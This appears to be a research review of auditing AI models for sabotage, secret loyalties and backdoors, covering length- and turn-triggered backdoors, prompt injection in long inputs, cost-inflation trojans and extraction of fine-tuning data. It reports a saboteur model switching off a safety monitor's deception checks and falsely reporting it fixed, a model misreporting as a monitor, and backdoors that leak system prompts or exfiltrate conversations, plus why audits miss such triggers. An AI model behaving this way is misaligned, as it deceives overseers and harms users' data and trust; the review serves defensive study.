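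### Three saboteurs that did not hide

Anthropic uses its Claude models to write research code, generate training data and help assess new models. A model trying to harm the company could therefore damage its successors. Anthropic has cited its pre-release audits as evidence that current models are not doing this. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an audit would detect a model that was.

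The researchers prepared five models, all derived from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two were benign. The other three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, breaking code or giving unhelpful answers, but mostly behaved normally elsewhere. All five scored about the same on standard capability tests. The researchers call the saboteurs "overt" because they were not trained to evade an audit. The word fits two of them less well, since they had learned from examples of subtler sabotage, but all three sometimes did things that were clearly deliberate. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It switched off the monitor's checks for deception and self-preservation, then reported the problem fixed.

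The audit was a lighter version of the one Anthropic performs before a release. Petri generated about 2,100 conversations from some 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the real audits, then had two hours to judge blind which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and would have tried hard to block their release.

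His estimate for the benign models was below 50%, but not low enough to clear them. Both behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic sells, and one gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. These warning signs would have led to more investigation in a real audit. The auditor could tell the two groups apart in this test, but five models are too few to estimate how often such an audit would wrongly flag a benign model.

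Petri on its own exposed only the most destructive saboteur. For the other two, its summary reports did not mention sabotage, and their average scores were no worse than those of the benign models. It had nevertheless found the evidence. Its notes on individual conversations almost always identified the sabotage correctly, but that information disappeared when it combined thousands of conversations into one report. Suppose ten conversations out of 2,100 each score nine points higher than usual. The average rises by

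$$\frac{10 \times 9}{2100} \approx 0.04$$

which is invisible among models that already misbehave in assorted minor ways. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Treutlein and colleagues note that the averages would have been enough if the benign models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones, so the human reader may matter less in an ordinary audit than in this one.

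They think the audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. They do not extend this conclusion to a model that only does slightly worse work than it could, hides its aims, or behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Slight underperformance would be especially hard to catch because no single conversation would prove it, and an auditor would have to compare average performance across many tasks. The saboteurs were also easier to detect because they misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic and stated their goal in reasoning that the auditor could read.

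Both audits relied on Petri, so their different results don't show that Anthropic's method works and the one Lamerton and Roger used does not. The audits also differed in concealment and in what the auditors knew. Bowman knew that some of the models might be sabotaging Anthropic, so he knew both the target and the kind of harm. That puts him much closer to level 5 than to level 1 in the loyalty study's terms. An auditor who had to consider every company a model might be sabotaging would have had a harder job.

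### More behaviours, and a look inside the model

*AuditBench* (2026) uses a larger set of test models, which helps show how much these results depend on the particular behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. One is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, while others, such as constant flattery, are less harmful. They also trained the models not to confess, then had an AI agent try to identify each model's hidden behaviour. The agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was correct.

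With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. That is far better than the zero success rates in the loyalty study, but much of the difference comes from behaviours that show up in ordinary answers, such as flattery, which an agent can notice without knowing what to look for. The agent rarely identified a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, which is much closer to a loyalty. With a tool that made the model write the user's messages, the agent identified this behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

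The best tool overall raised the success rate to 58.0%, while Petri's summaries lowered it slightly, to 30.9%. Petri's standard instructions focus on dramatic situations with opportunities for sabotage, and the agent tended to follow those leads at the expense of its own ideas. This focus may also help explain why Petri did well against saboteurs but badly against a loyalty that appeared only with a particular politician and a particular kind of user.

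The results of all these tests could change if the auditor can see inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow subject alters a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, even when the text is unrelated. Comparing these activations with the original model's can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. Lamerton and Roger did not try internal methods and suggest that others try them on their models.

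The evidence so far is only moderately encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues found that internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but had no effect or lowered it on the others. Averaged over all the tools they tested, the success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how they had trained the model, even though the hidden behaviours were the same. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the results of four internal methods also depended on how the model was trained, and that few patterns held across behaviours, methods and model designs.

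How well an auditing tool works also depends on which behaviour was planted. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent audited 163 models with planted biases. All three internal methods helped it find biases about race, but one made it noticeably worse at finding biases about age. A tool's success at finding one loyalty is therefore weak evidence that it would find another. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than problems that develop naturally, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of the model.

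### Grok 4 and the question of intent

In the audits, the researchers knew what they had planted. Outside the laboratory, an observer sees only the behaviour, which can reveal little about its cause, as an episode from July 2025 shows.

Shortly after Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that the model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), the data scientist Jeremy Howard counted 64 citations in one answer about Israel and Palestine, 54 of which concerned Musk's views. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* reproduces a passage from the model's visible reasoning, which included the words "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered".

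A model could have produced all of this because xAI had deliberately trained it to serve its owner, because it had a concealed instruction, or because it had inferred whose opinion it should hold. In *Grok*, the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the searches on his first attempt and then looked for an instruction. Grok 4 readily repeated its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before each conversation. The prompt did not mention Musk, and it instructed the model to find sources representing all sides of a controversial question.

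The behaviour also depended on wording. Willison had first asked whom Grok supported. When he asked whom one should support, it ran several searches and produced a table comparing each side's arguments. When another user asked for Grok's own view, it searched for its own earlier statements, without referring to Musk, and reached the opposite answer. Willison guessed that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

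On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt to require independent analysis. The company had an obvious interest in this account, but it matches the model's visible reasoning and the effect of rewording the question, so an accident seems the most likely explanation. The change to the prompt isn't evidence either way, because a new instruction might suppress the searches whatever their cause. To settle this, an investigator would need records of the training data, the instructions used during training, and who had changed them.

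There was also little published material to compare the behaviour with. Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who called the behaviour concerning and undocumented and wondered which tests xAI had run before the release.

Whether the Grok 4 episode counts as a secret loyalty depends on whether the definition requires intent. The abstract of *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* does not mention intent, so an accidental loyalty could qualify. The accompanying research agenda requires intent, and treats Grok 4 as an illustration of what such behaviour might look like. A user who receives a slanted answer has the same complaint whether the loyalty was accidental or planted. The developer should respond differently, because an accidental loyalty calls for better training, while a planted one means that someone with access is still at large.

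### Whether secret loyalties need separate study

Kwon and colleagues argue that researchers should prioritise secret loyalties as a distinct threat, and their two main pieces of evidence are Grok 4 and the Qwen models. Forethought, a research organisation, had already warned in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) that a malicious actor could plant such loyalties in advanced systems and use them to seize power.

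Kwon and colleagues start by distinguishing open from hidden loyalties. If a developer publishes a rule telling its model to favour the company, customers can leave, journalists can write about it and regulators can object. None of them can respond to a loyalty they do not know about, so finding it becomes a technical problem. Research on accidental misalignment does not fully cover this problem, because a planted loyalty has a particular beneficiary. Defenders can therefore test whether the model treats a given person or government better than comparable ones.

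One research agenda describes existing defences against hidden loyalty as inadequate. A serious behavioural test would have to cover many principals in situations where their interests are at stake, with comparisons for each. Tests of a model's internals would have to distinguish special treatment of an actor from ordinary knowledge about that actor. Monitoring a model in use could limit it to minor favours, but an attacker inside the training pipeline might corrupt the monitor too. The agenda cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples planted a backdoor in a safety classifier. It therefore recommends that monitors come from an independent source, that developers restrict access to training even for executives, and that governments buy AI systems from several companies.

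The case for testing for hidden loyalty separately is convincing. General audits missed the politician models at the first two levels. Knowing the beneficiary's name helped most, and a general search for bad behaviour would not be designed to supply it. There is less evidence that the danger is already close, since the Qwen models are small and Grok 4's behaviour was probably accidental.

Dave Banerjee, who worked on that paper and on *AI Integrity*, gives a more encouraging view in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, also from May 2026. He expects secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years, once AI systems can train their own successors and pass a loyalty on to them. But he argues that defenders have five advantages against an attacker that they lack against accidental misalignment.

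Defenders can copy the attack by planting the same kind of loyalty in a test model, studying the traces it leaves, and looking for those traces in other models. Banerjee calls this a possibility, not a prediction, and the *AuditBench* results support his caution. Tools that worked on models trained in one way often failed on models trained in another, so defenders would need to guess the attacker's method fairly well.

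Banerjee also expects attackers to have an AI do the technical research, so a human must at some point tell it what to do. Developers could monitor those human messages, which are much easier to understand than the output of a very capable AI. This would not catch an outsider who plants text on the web. It may also miss the people who worry Banerjee most, since he points out that senior executives can bypass security and monitoring requirements.

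A third advantage is that one attacker is unlikely to compromise every leading company, so models from different companies could check each other's work. Misalignment, by contrast, might affect all of the models at once. The argument is strong for insider attacks but weaker for attacks through public data, because many developers collect text from the same websites. No experiment has shown that web text can plant a loyalty of this kind, but if it could, several companies' models might end up with the same one. Banerjee himself thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull well ahead of the others, which would leave no comparable models to check its own.

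Catching an attacker also has lasting value, because the company can dismiss or prosecute them and then retrain the model, whereas retraining may reproduce an accidental flaw. But investigators must first trace the loyalty to whoever planted it. Banerjee concedes that this is harder with foreign states, and the Grok 4 episode suggests that even deciding whether there was an attacker could take more evidence than the public normally has.

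His last advantage is the limited number of plausible principals. He estimates about 25 high-priority ones, such as senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 others if one includes everybody with access to training at the leading companies. This suits the finding that auditors did better once they knew the principal, but Lamerton and Roger point out that each principal must be combined with each circumstance that might activate the loyalty. If an auditor considers $n_A$ principals and $n_c$ circumstances and holds $m$ conversations for each pair, the total is

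$$N = n_A \times n_c \times m$$

Testing 25 principals in 100 circumstances, with the 20 conversations per pair that Lamerton and Roger suggest, would take 50,000 conversations, about 24 times as many as in Anthropic's test. A large developer could probably run that many. Testing 2,000 principals would take four million, and the circumstances are harder to list than the principals. The tester would also have to compare the results with those of a clean model, which the buyer of a finished model may not have.

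Banerjee claims only that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment. He thinks that managing the problem in practice depends on the leading companies putting the necessary monitoring, logging and security in place, and he is not confident that they are doing so now.

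## Attacks that depend on long inputs

The amount of text a model receives can activate a hidden behaviour, just as a name, a topic or a kind of user can. This amount grows during a chat because the chatbot's software resends the earlier conversation with each new message. All of this text has to fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once.

The working label "long-context corruption" can refer to three attacks. In the first, an attacker trains a model to misbehave once its input reaches a certain length. In the second, an attacker aims to make the model perform worse on long inputs, so that it might miss clauses in a long contract but still answer short questions well. In the third, someone hides harmful text in a long document and gives it to a model that nobody has tampered with. Only the first two are attacks on training. All three concern input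 length, whereas *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) studies a backdoor that lengthens the output, which mainly raises running costs.

### Input length as the trigger

A language model processes the tokens of its input in parallel, and its attention mechanism does not by itself register their order. Designers therefore give the model information about each token's position, without which it could not distinguish "the tenant sued the landlord" from "the landlord sued the tenant". This information also reflects the input's length, so training can link a behaviour to length much as it can link one to a word.

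*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, May 2026) tested whether poisoned fine-tuning data could create such a connection. The attacker supplies part of the data but does not control the training. There were three kinds of trigger: any length above a threshold, any length within a range, and one exact length. The triggered inputs were ordinary text with no code word.

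The first experiments used classification, where success is easy to check. The model sorted news articles into four topics, and the backdoor made it choose the attacker's topic when the input met the length condition. The attack succeeded more than 96% of the time with every kind of trigger in Gemma-3, Qwen-3, Phi-4 and Olmo-3, all openly available models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. A clean model chose the same topic for 25% of these inputs, so the backdoor raised the rate by roughly 75 percentage points. On inputs that did not meet the length condition, Gemma-3 sorted 91.0% of articles correctly with an exact-length backdoor and 91.7% without one.

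Success rates were similar in versions of Gemma-3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Success rates also exceeded 99% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. However, accuracy on untriggered MMLU inputs fell by about 5.6 points, which a careful developer might notice.

These inputs were not long by current standards. The threshold in the team's detailed analysis of news sorting was 90 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. The experiments show that a model can learn to use length as a condition, but not that it could learn a threshold of 50,000 tokens.

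To check that the models were responding to position, the team took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, too short to trigger the backdoor, and changed only the position information. When every position was shifted by the same amount, the model chose the attacker's topic 24.2% of the time, about as often as a clean model would. Doubling the spacing between positions raised this to 81.7%, and tripling it raised it to 100%. With tripled spacing, even a 30-token input spans nearly 90 positions. Adding blank tokens that the model was set to ignore had no effect. The backdoor therefore depended on the distances between the tokens the model attends to, which rules out explanations such as odd wording in the poisoned examples.

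### How much clean data would contradict the trigger

Ninety poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91.4%, with considerable variation. Ninety examples may not be enough in a developer's real fine-tuning data, because long inputs, unlike rare code words, are common in clean data, and each one paired with a normal response trains the model against the backdoor.

Wen and colleagues tested this by adding up to 100 examples that met the length condition but had correct labels. Their standard training set for this task contained 300 poisoned examples.

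| Kind of trigger | Success with 20 contradicting examples | With 50 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact length | 96.9% | 96.7% | 78.1% |
| A range of lengths | 98.1% | 96.2% | 86.7% |
| Any length above a threshold | 98.0% | 96.4% | 94.9% |

The threshold trigger held up best, but clean training data would also contradict it most often in practice. A large instruction dataset could easily contain thousands of clean inputs longer than 90 tokens, and the team did not test anything close to that ratio. Few clean inputs would match the exact-length trigger, so its weakness in the table may matter less in practice.

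### Leaking prompts and conversations

The team then tested more harmful behaviours. In one, the model revealed its system prompt when the user's input passed 64 tokens. The rate rose gradually, from 15% of trials at 60 tokens to 75% at 65 and 100% from 67 onwards. The model also revealed system prompts it had not seen in training, and usually even ones made of random characters, so it had learned to copy whatever instructions were present.

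In the other attack, nobody had to enter a trigger on purpose. The researchers trained a model to put the conversation in a request to an email tool once the conversation was long enough. They then simulated an innocent user.

| Length of conversation | Trials | Wrote the tool request | Copied the conversation correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 tokens | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 500 to 700 tokens | 46 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
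| Over 700 tokens | 32 | 78.1% | 75.0% |

The 75% represents 24 of 32 trials, so its standard error is about 8 percentage points. The scoring compared only the first 30 tokens of the copied text with the real conversation, so a model that copied the opening and then invented the rest would still have counted as leaking it. The increase with length is too large to be sampling noise, but the experiment does not show how often a whole conversation would have leaked.

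Wen and colleagues call this a proof of concept and do not assume that the surrounding software would carry out the request. They note that the danger is less direct when a model has no tools or a person must approve each action, and that exact-length triggers require knowing precisely how the victim's system formats and counts its input. They ran all their experiments on open models in a laboratory, not on commercial products.

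Later training weakened the backdoor without removing it. The team fine-tuned a model that had been backdoored to reveal its system prompt on clean news articles. The attack's success rate fell to about 40%, while the model sorted news almost as well as one that had never contained a backdoor (91.6% against 91.7%). The experiment covered only one sequence of two unrelated tasks, and the second contained nothing designed to discourage leaking prompts, so it gives little indication of what safety training would do.

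### Damage to long-input performance

No public study appears to have tested the second meaning directly, by corrupting a model's training to make it worse at handling long inputs. Some work has a similar name or subject. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) proposes deliberate poisoning as a way to learn how the ability to use long texts arises from training data, but it does not test an attack on that ability. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) uses "context poisoning" for the difficulty of finding relevant evidence among many similar passages, which occurs without any attack.

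A model's performance can fall sharply on long inputs even when no one has tampered with its training. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 safety guards, models that check text for unsafe content, and found that the share of unsafe content they caught fell by more than 50% on average as the surrounding text grew. In a further test of six guards with harmless conversation as the surrounding text, the share fell from 68.7% at about 250 tokens to 27.3% at about 32,000. An investigator who saw only those two numbers might wrongly suspect sabotage.

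A study of deliberate damage would therefore need to compare a suspect model with a clean one at each length. If $A$ is a model's score, the damage specific to long inputs is

$$\Delta = \big(A_{\text{clean}}^{\text{long}} - A_{\text{suspect}}^{\text{long}}\big) - \big(A_{\text{clean}}^{\text{short}} - A_{\text{suspect}}^{\text{short}}\big)$$

Suppose a clean model scores 90% on short documents and 60% on long ones, and a suspect model scores 88% and 45%. The suspect model's score falls by 43 points, but 30 of those match the clean model's ordinary decline. The remaining 13 points are the suspect model's extra loss on long inputs, which a harmless difference in training might explain.

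The nearest published experiment, *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026), concerns long conversations. The attacker tampers with the code that calculates a model's errors during fine-tuning but leaves the stored training data unchanged. The resulting backdoor activates at the ninth reply. In the main version, the model then gives a fixed response chosen by the attacker, and it did so in 98.1% of the targeted replies across four open models. In another version, it answers the question in a single sentence, leaving out much of what a normal reply would include.

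GPT-4 graded this second version on a ten-point scale. From the ninth reply onwards, the four models scored 1.9 to 3.3 points below their clean counterparts. In earlier replies, they scored between 0.4 points below and 0.2 points above them. Subtracting the earlier difference from the later one, as in the formula, leaves a loss of 2.0 to 3.0 points specific to the later replies.

This attack deliberately damages long conversations, but the number of replies appears to activate it, not the amount of text. Lu and colleagues separated the two using the fixed-response version of one model. At the ninth reply, the backdoor worked in 96.9% to 98.6% of cases, whether the input averaged about 1,800 or 3,900 tokens. At the eighth reply, it almost never activated, even with about 3,800 tokens. A user who gave the model one very long document and asked a single question would probably not activate it.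 The experiment also doesn't show that the model became worse at finding or combining information in a long text, since it had only learned to give short answers late in a conversation.

### Harmful text in a long prompt

More papers have studied the third meaning. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or a job application. In knowledge corruption, the hidden text contains false information that leads the model to a wrong answer. *FlashRT* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested both attacks on models that had already finished training.

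*FlashRT* tests prompt injection on documents averaging between about 8,700 and 18,400 words and counts an attack as successful if the output contains the attacker's chosen wrong answer. Against Llama-3.1-8B, handwritten injections succeeded in 6% to 60% of cases, depending on the dataset, while text found by an automated search succeeded in 94% to 100%. The paper's main contribution is to make such searches use less time and memory. On one dataset, its method took about 17 minutes on average and 54 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 46 minutes and 165 gigabytes for a standard method. This makes thorough testing possible for groups with limited equipment.

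These results do not fill the gap left by the missing studies of long-input damage, because *FlashRT* varies the input to a fixed model, while a study of training would need to vary the model and test each version on the same documents. A high success rate shows that planted text can mislead a sound model, but not whether someone has made the model worse at handling long documents that contain no planted text. A model could have that fault even if it resisted every injection.

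Research on prompt injection suggests that tests on short inputs can be a poor guide to how well a defence works on longer tasks. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained to resist prompt injection. On earlier benchmarks, most of which use inputs of at most a few hundred tokens, attacks succeeded close to 0% of the time. When the model had to review long, artificially generated research papers, one existing attack succeeded every time. Length may not explain the whole difference, because the task changed too. Against an undefended model, the simplest attack succeeded in 100% of paper reviews but only 21% of email summaries, although both used long inputs.

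### Tests that never deliver the trigger

A test with only 50-token questions cannot reveal a backdoor that activates at 700 tokens, however many questions it includes. Similarly, an audit that ends every conversation after five replies will miss a backdoor that activates on the ninth. Lu and colleagues point out that testers have limited budgets, so they can run fewer conversations if each one is longer.

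One of the defences tested in *MetaBackdoor* detected the backdoor only when the inputs were already fairly long. It adds unrelated text to an input several times and checks whether the model keeps giving the same answer, which would suggest that a trigger is controlling the output. The score measures how much the answers vary, so a low score is suspicious. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the backdoored model scored 1.04 and the clean one 0.98, so the backdoored model did not look suspicious. For inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, the scores were 0.01 and 0.79. The added text was about 60 tokens long, so it happened to push the longer inputs well past the 90-token threshold that triggers the backdoor.

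Testers can also prepare a suitable input that never reaches the model intact. When a conversation exceeds the space available, the surrounding software may cut off the beginning or the end, keep only recent messages, or replace older ones with a summary. Any of these can delete a trigger phrase or make the input too short to activate a trigger based on length. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research on language models and security, lists input truncation among nine common pitfalls and examines 72 papers to see how widespread the pitfalls are.

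If a trigger reaches the model in a share $d$ of the tests, and the backdoor activates in a share $a$ of those cases and never otherwise, the tester will observe

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{observed}} = d \times a$$

Suppose a tester runs 100 long conversations, the software deletes the trigger from 75 of them, and the backdoor activates in 24 of the other 25. The observed success rate is 24%, although the backdoor works 96% of the time when the trigger reaches the model. If the software deletes every trigger, the observed rate is zero and the model looks safe. Testers can avoid this error by recording the exact tokens the model received, after all cutting and summarising, and counting only the tests in which the trigger remained.

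The lower figure, 24%, may be a fair estimate of the risk in a product that shortens conversations in the same way as the test. But it is weak evidence of the risk from the same model in a product with a larger context window.

A filter in *MetaBackdoor* had a similar effect. It removes words that look out of place, and at its most aggressive setting it reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 90.5%. The inputs contained no suspicious words, but the filter shortened them from an average of 100 tokens to about 90, so some probably fell below the length threshold. The drop is therefore not evidence that the filter partly succeeded at detecting the trigger.

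### Comparing equivalent prompts at different lengths

Wen and colleagues think length triggers can be detected. They recommend that testers write inputs with similar meanings and controlled lengths, then look for abrupt changes in behaviour. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, a report for security professionals on the study, gives the example of comparing equivalent prompts at 500 and 5,000 tokens.

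The principle is sound, but two lengths are too few. Both of those prompts would be longer than the 64- and 90-token thresholds in the study, so a model with either backdoor might misbehave at both lengths. A tester would then have to recognise the misbehaviour without a normal response to compare it with. The comparison would have a good chance of exposing the model that leaked conversations, because that model rarely leaked them below 500 tokens. It would miss a trigger that covers only a range between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens.

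Testers also need to compare the results with those from a clean model, because harmless added text can change behaviour too. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that models refuse harmful requests much less often as the surrounding text grows. Both models should be tested with the same added text, because its type also matters. In *LongGuard*, the six safety guards caught 49.0% of unsafe content at about 32,000 tokens when it was surrounded by computer code, compared with 27.3% when it was surrounded by conversation. How suddenly behaviour changes may help to distinguish a backdoor from ordinary decline, since the prompt-leaking backdoor went from 15% to 100% within seven tokens, while the guards declined over thousands.

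Wen and colleagues recommend this check without measuring how often it would find a backdoor or raise a false alarm. It would take a lot of computation at the lengths current models accept. Suppose a tester tries 200 requests at 20 evenly spaced lengths, from 5,000 to 100,000 tokens. The model would have to process 210 million tokens, about 100 times as many as if all 4,000 prompts were 500 tokens long. The test could still miss a backdoor that activates only in a narrow range of lengths between two of those tested. Varying length alone would also miss another version in *MetaBackdoor*, which activates only when the input is long enough and contains a particular token.

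## Raising running costs and stealing fine-tuning data

An attacker can also make a model give correct answers that are several times longer than the user wanted, which raises the cost of running it. Another model can answer every question well but contain a backdoor that lets its creator retrieve other people's private training data. A tester who checks the answers for harmful or false content may miss both problems.

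### Longer answers at a higher price

Many commercial providers charge for each token, and some charge about five times as much for output as for input. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Penn State University, tests whether poisoned fine-tuning data can raise the cost of using a model. The researchers trained four open models to write either short or long summaries: Qwen3 with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 1 and 12 billion. They poisoned 2% of the training examples that asked for a short summary, so that a trigger would make the model write a long one instead.

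The main measure is the inflation rate. If $L$ is the average length of a model's short summaries in tokens, then

$$\text{IR} = \frac{L_{\text{with trigger}}}{L_{\text{without trigger}}}$$

The table gives this ratio for two triggers, each averaged over ten training runs. Where the two results differ, it shows both.

| Model | Summaries of lawsuits | Summaries of news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 6.7 and 6.8 | 1.9 and 2.3 |
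| Qwen3, 8 billion | 6.8 and 7.3 | 1.6 and 2.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 6.2 and 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 6.4 and 7.0 | 2.1 and 2.0 |

In clean models, the same phrases changed summary length by less than 7%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' summaries were 95 to 112% as long as those of clean models, so the attack had little effect on ordinary requests. The increase in length depended much less on model size than on the documents. The long example summaries were about five times the length of the short ones in the lawsuit data and about three times in the news data, so the sevenfold increase partly reflects the researchers' choice of dataset.

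In another version, the trigger was an ordinary way of asking for a short summary, and similar wordings also activated the backdoor, so a user could trigger it by accident. Clean models also wrote noticeably longer summaries for some of these wordings, so the poison caused only part of the increase.

### Whether the longer answers were still good

A language model scored the summaries from 1 to 5 for relevance and for consistency with the source. With one of the triggers, the smallest Qwen model's lawsuit summaries scored 3.88 for relevance, compared with 3.63 for its normal short summaries and 3.91 for the long ones it wrote on request. The consistency scores were 4.36, 4.26 and 4.34, respectively. The other models showed the same pattern, so the extra text was not padding or invention.

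However, the researchers had told the judge to ignore length. That is sensible when checking for invented content, but length was the only thing that had gone wrong. A user who asked for one sentence and received a paragraph would probably notice, but a company that summarises thousands of documents automatically might not, especially if it monitors only accuracy. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, similarly argue that a monitor that tracks only answer quality may miss an attack that mainly raises the cost of computation.

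Two earlier studies lengthened the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and accuracy did not always stay the same. The results in *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) only partly support its claim that a backdoor made reasoning more than 17 times longer on a set of mathematics problems without affecting the final answers. Two models, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, both reasoned about 17 times longer. The larger one lost no accuracy, but the smaller one's accuracy fell by 37% on those problems and by 82% on an easier set. The study also counted an attack as successful if the reasoning was more than twice its usual length, so nearly every test has a success rate of 100%, whether the reasoning grew ninefold or sixtyfold. The success rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the added cost.

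On the same set of mathematics problems, the stronger version of the attack in *BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025) made five models reason 3.1 to 3.9 times as long as clean models given the same prompts. Their accuracy was also 28 to 36 percentage points higher, probably in part because of the extra reasoning. A monitor that tracked only accuracy would have recorded this attack as an improvement, and a user might have considered the better answers worth the money.

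### A worked example of the cost

Suppose a company summarises 100,000 lawsuits and pays $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. In the Penn State dataset, the average document has 1,108 tokens and the average short summary has 30. If the trigger makes each summary 6.7 times as long, as it did for the smallest Qwen model, the average summary grows to 201 tokens.

| | Normal summaries | Every request triggered |
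|---|---|---|
| Input | $110.80 | $110.80 |
| Output | $15.00 | $100.50 |
| Total | $125.80 | $211.30 |

The company pays 6.7 times as much for output, but its total bill rises by 68% because most of the cost was originally for reading the documents. For news articles, with 877 tokens of input, 65 of output and an inflation rate of 1.9, the bill would rise by about 24%. The increase would be much closer to the full inflation rate for a service that gives long answers to short questions.

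These figures assume that every request contains the trigger. If only one lawsuit request in twenty did, the bill would rise by about 3.4%, which a company could easily mistake for normal variation. If the customer had a flat subscription, the provider would bear the extra cost. Gu and colleagues point out that whether the extra work also makes a service slow or unavailable depends on the system around the model, including its spare capacity and time limits.

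### Limits, detection and repair

Limiting output length is the obvious defence, and it works best against extreme attacks, such as one that Gu and colleagues describe in which a poisoned model never stops writing. It does much less against an attack that lengthens a summary from 30 tokens to 201. The Penn State researchers allowed up to 512 tokens for lawsuit summaries, so a typical triggered summary was well within the limit. A 60-token limit would have stopped most of the increase, but it would also have cut off the long summaries that some users wanted. A developer could set a different limit for each kind of request if the software can tell how long an answer the user expects.

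The researchers also built a detector that needs no access to the training data. It searches for phrases that make a model write much more without openly asking it to. For the two triggers in the table of inflation rates, it flagged 154 of 160 poisoned models and 13 of 80 clean ones. A simpler search that looked only for longer output flagged all 160 poisoned models but also 66 of the clean ones, because any model writes more when asked for detail.

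A false alarm rate of 16% is still high, since most of the models a company checks will probably be clean. For the longer of the two triggers, the full procedure would also take 30 to 87 hours on a single graphics processor, depending on the model. But the repair worked well. After the researchers fine-tuned the poisoned models on 300 clean examples combined with the trigger phrases the detector had found, the real triggers lengthened summaries by only 0 to 14%.

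This detector was designed to catch changes in length, so a defender has to suspect that objective before using it. Few defences take this approach. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, report that most methods for controlling excessive output aim to save money in normal use, not to resist an attacker. They also found no standard way to evaluate such attacks.

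### Recovering another company's training data

The other attack steals fine-tuning data that may not exist yet when the attacker plants the backdoor. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICLR) studies an attacker who creates and publishes an open model with a backdoor. A company then downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private data and offers the result to customers. The attacker uses that service as a customer, and the backdoor makes the model repeat parts of the company's data. The attacker needs no access to the company's computers or to the weights of its fine-tuned model.

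Unlike the earlier pretraining attack that revealed prompts from the current conversation, this one exposes text from training, which could include questions from many different people.

The researchers tested versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Two public datasets of 5,000 examples each, one of general instructions and one with many finance questions, served as the private data. The attack recovers the queries in the data, not the answers. The researchers argue that the queries are more valuable because a thief can use a strong model to generate new answers. This argument is convincing for a carefully written set of mathematics problems, but less so for a law firm whose value lies in its lawyers' answers. But the queries can still contain personal details.

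### How recovery was measured

One measure compares each response with the most similar private query. If $x$ is the query, $r$ is the response, and $p$ is the opening that they share word for word, then

$$\text{match ratio} = \frac{2|p|}{|x|+|r|}$$

where the bars mean length in tokens. If the query and the response both have 20 tokens and the first 15 agree, the ratio is 0.75. The measure is strict about early mistakes. A response with the wrong second word would score close to zero even if it went on to reveal a customer's name and account number, so a low match ratio does not prove that nothing sensitive leaked.

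The other measure is the share of private queries that the model reproduced exactly at least once. In a realistic test, where the attacker knew nothing specific about the data, the highest result was 76.3%, or about 3,800 of 5,000 queries. When the attacker had some information about how the queries began, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reproduced 94.9%.

Models without the backdoor also leaked some data. In one comparison using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack recovered 39.6% of the queries when the model had the backdoor and less than 10% when it didn't.

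These percentages don't account for queries that the model invents, and a real attacker has no copy of the data to check its output against. The 94.9% result took about a million responses, 200 for each private query. A company that monitors its service for large numbers of similar requests might notice the attack, but the researchers did not test this.

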